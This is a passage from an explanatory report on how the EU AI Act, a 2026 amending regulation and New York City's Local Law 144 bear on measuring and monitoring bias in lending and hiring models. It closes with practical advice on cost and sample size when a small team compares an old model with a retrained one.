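The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* systems, which include those used to assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). *Article 9*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose. The Act thus supports setting metrics and margins in advance, but Article 9 doesn't specify which fairness metrics to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

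Systems also need monitoring after release. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, to check that it still complies. They must write a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Financial institutions may build this monitoring into the systems they already run under financial services law. Article 72 doesn't specify a fairness metric, margin or audit interval, or require comparison with a frozen model.

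The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 72 is not in the postponed sections, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But it requires monitoring compliance with the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027.

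Retraining may count as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The original Act, unofficially reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. A lender that expects to retrain could therefore include its procedure and margins in the original documentation. The definition contains no numbers, so it doesn't settle whether a rise of 0.060 in PPD is substantial. A lender that substantially modifies a high-risk model bought from another company takes on the provider's duties.

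The 2026 regulation explains that a system lawfully on the market before the new rules apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives lenders a reason to avoid improving an old model, since a major redesign would bring it under the full rules.

The regulation also allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias when other data isn't enough. But they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender may therefore be unable to keep one held-out set with everyone's ethnicity for years. It can keep the models and the paired counts, and use fresh records for each audit.

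New York City's Local Law 144 requires regular measurement, though for hiring and promotion rather than lending. Since July 2023, as Facchini describes, employers have had to commission independent bias audits of their automated hiring tools, each valid for up to a year. For tools that select candidates, the city's rules require selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with impact ratios, which divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The lowest of these ratios is the DPR.

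The city specifies the metric but sets no pass mark, whereas the EU requires thresholds but lets providers choose the metrics. An employer could publish a low impact ratio and still satisfy the city's audit requirement, although it could face a claim under discrimination law. The city also doesn't require employers to compare versions of a tool. If an employer changes its tool two months after an audit, the published figures may describe a model it no longer uses.

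### Cost, and a version for small teams

Computing is usually the cheapest part of the evaluation for a lender with an ordinary loan model. Scoring 1,000 applicants with two versions takes very little time, and even twenty control runs are affordable. Outcomes are harder to collect because the lender may have to wait years to learn whether someone repaid a long loan, and it has to accept some losses if it lends to a random sample of people the model would reject. It can shorten the wait by using an early outcome, such as missed payments in the first year, but it has to apply the same definition to both models.

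A small team can limit itself to one protected attribute, one target and one guard, and it can leave out the control runs if it makes no claim about the effect of feedback. It still needs to keep the old model, run both versions on the same people, set its margins in advance and publish all its results, none of which requires many applicants.

With a quarter of the running example's data, the team would have 100 repayers in group A and 50 in group B. If the rates were the same, the interval for the change in EOD would run from about −0.15 to +0.03, so the team couldn't tell whether the gap had shrunk. If it had decided in advance to wait for all four quarters, it could keep running both models on new applicants for a year and add the quarterly paired counts together, which would give it as much data as the lender in the running example.

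In the meantime, the team can look at individual cases. A quarter of the data would contain eight or nine repayers who get different decisions from the two models, few enough for someone to read every file. Reading them might show that the new model rejects everyone with a particular employer, or that a missing income was read as zero, but it can't establish that the gap has changed.
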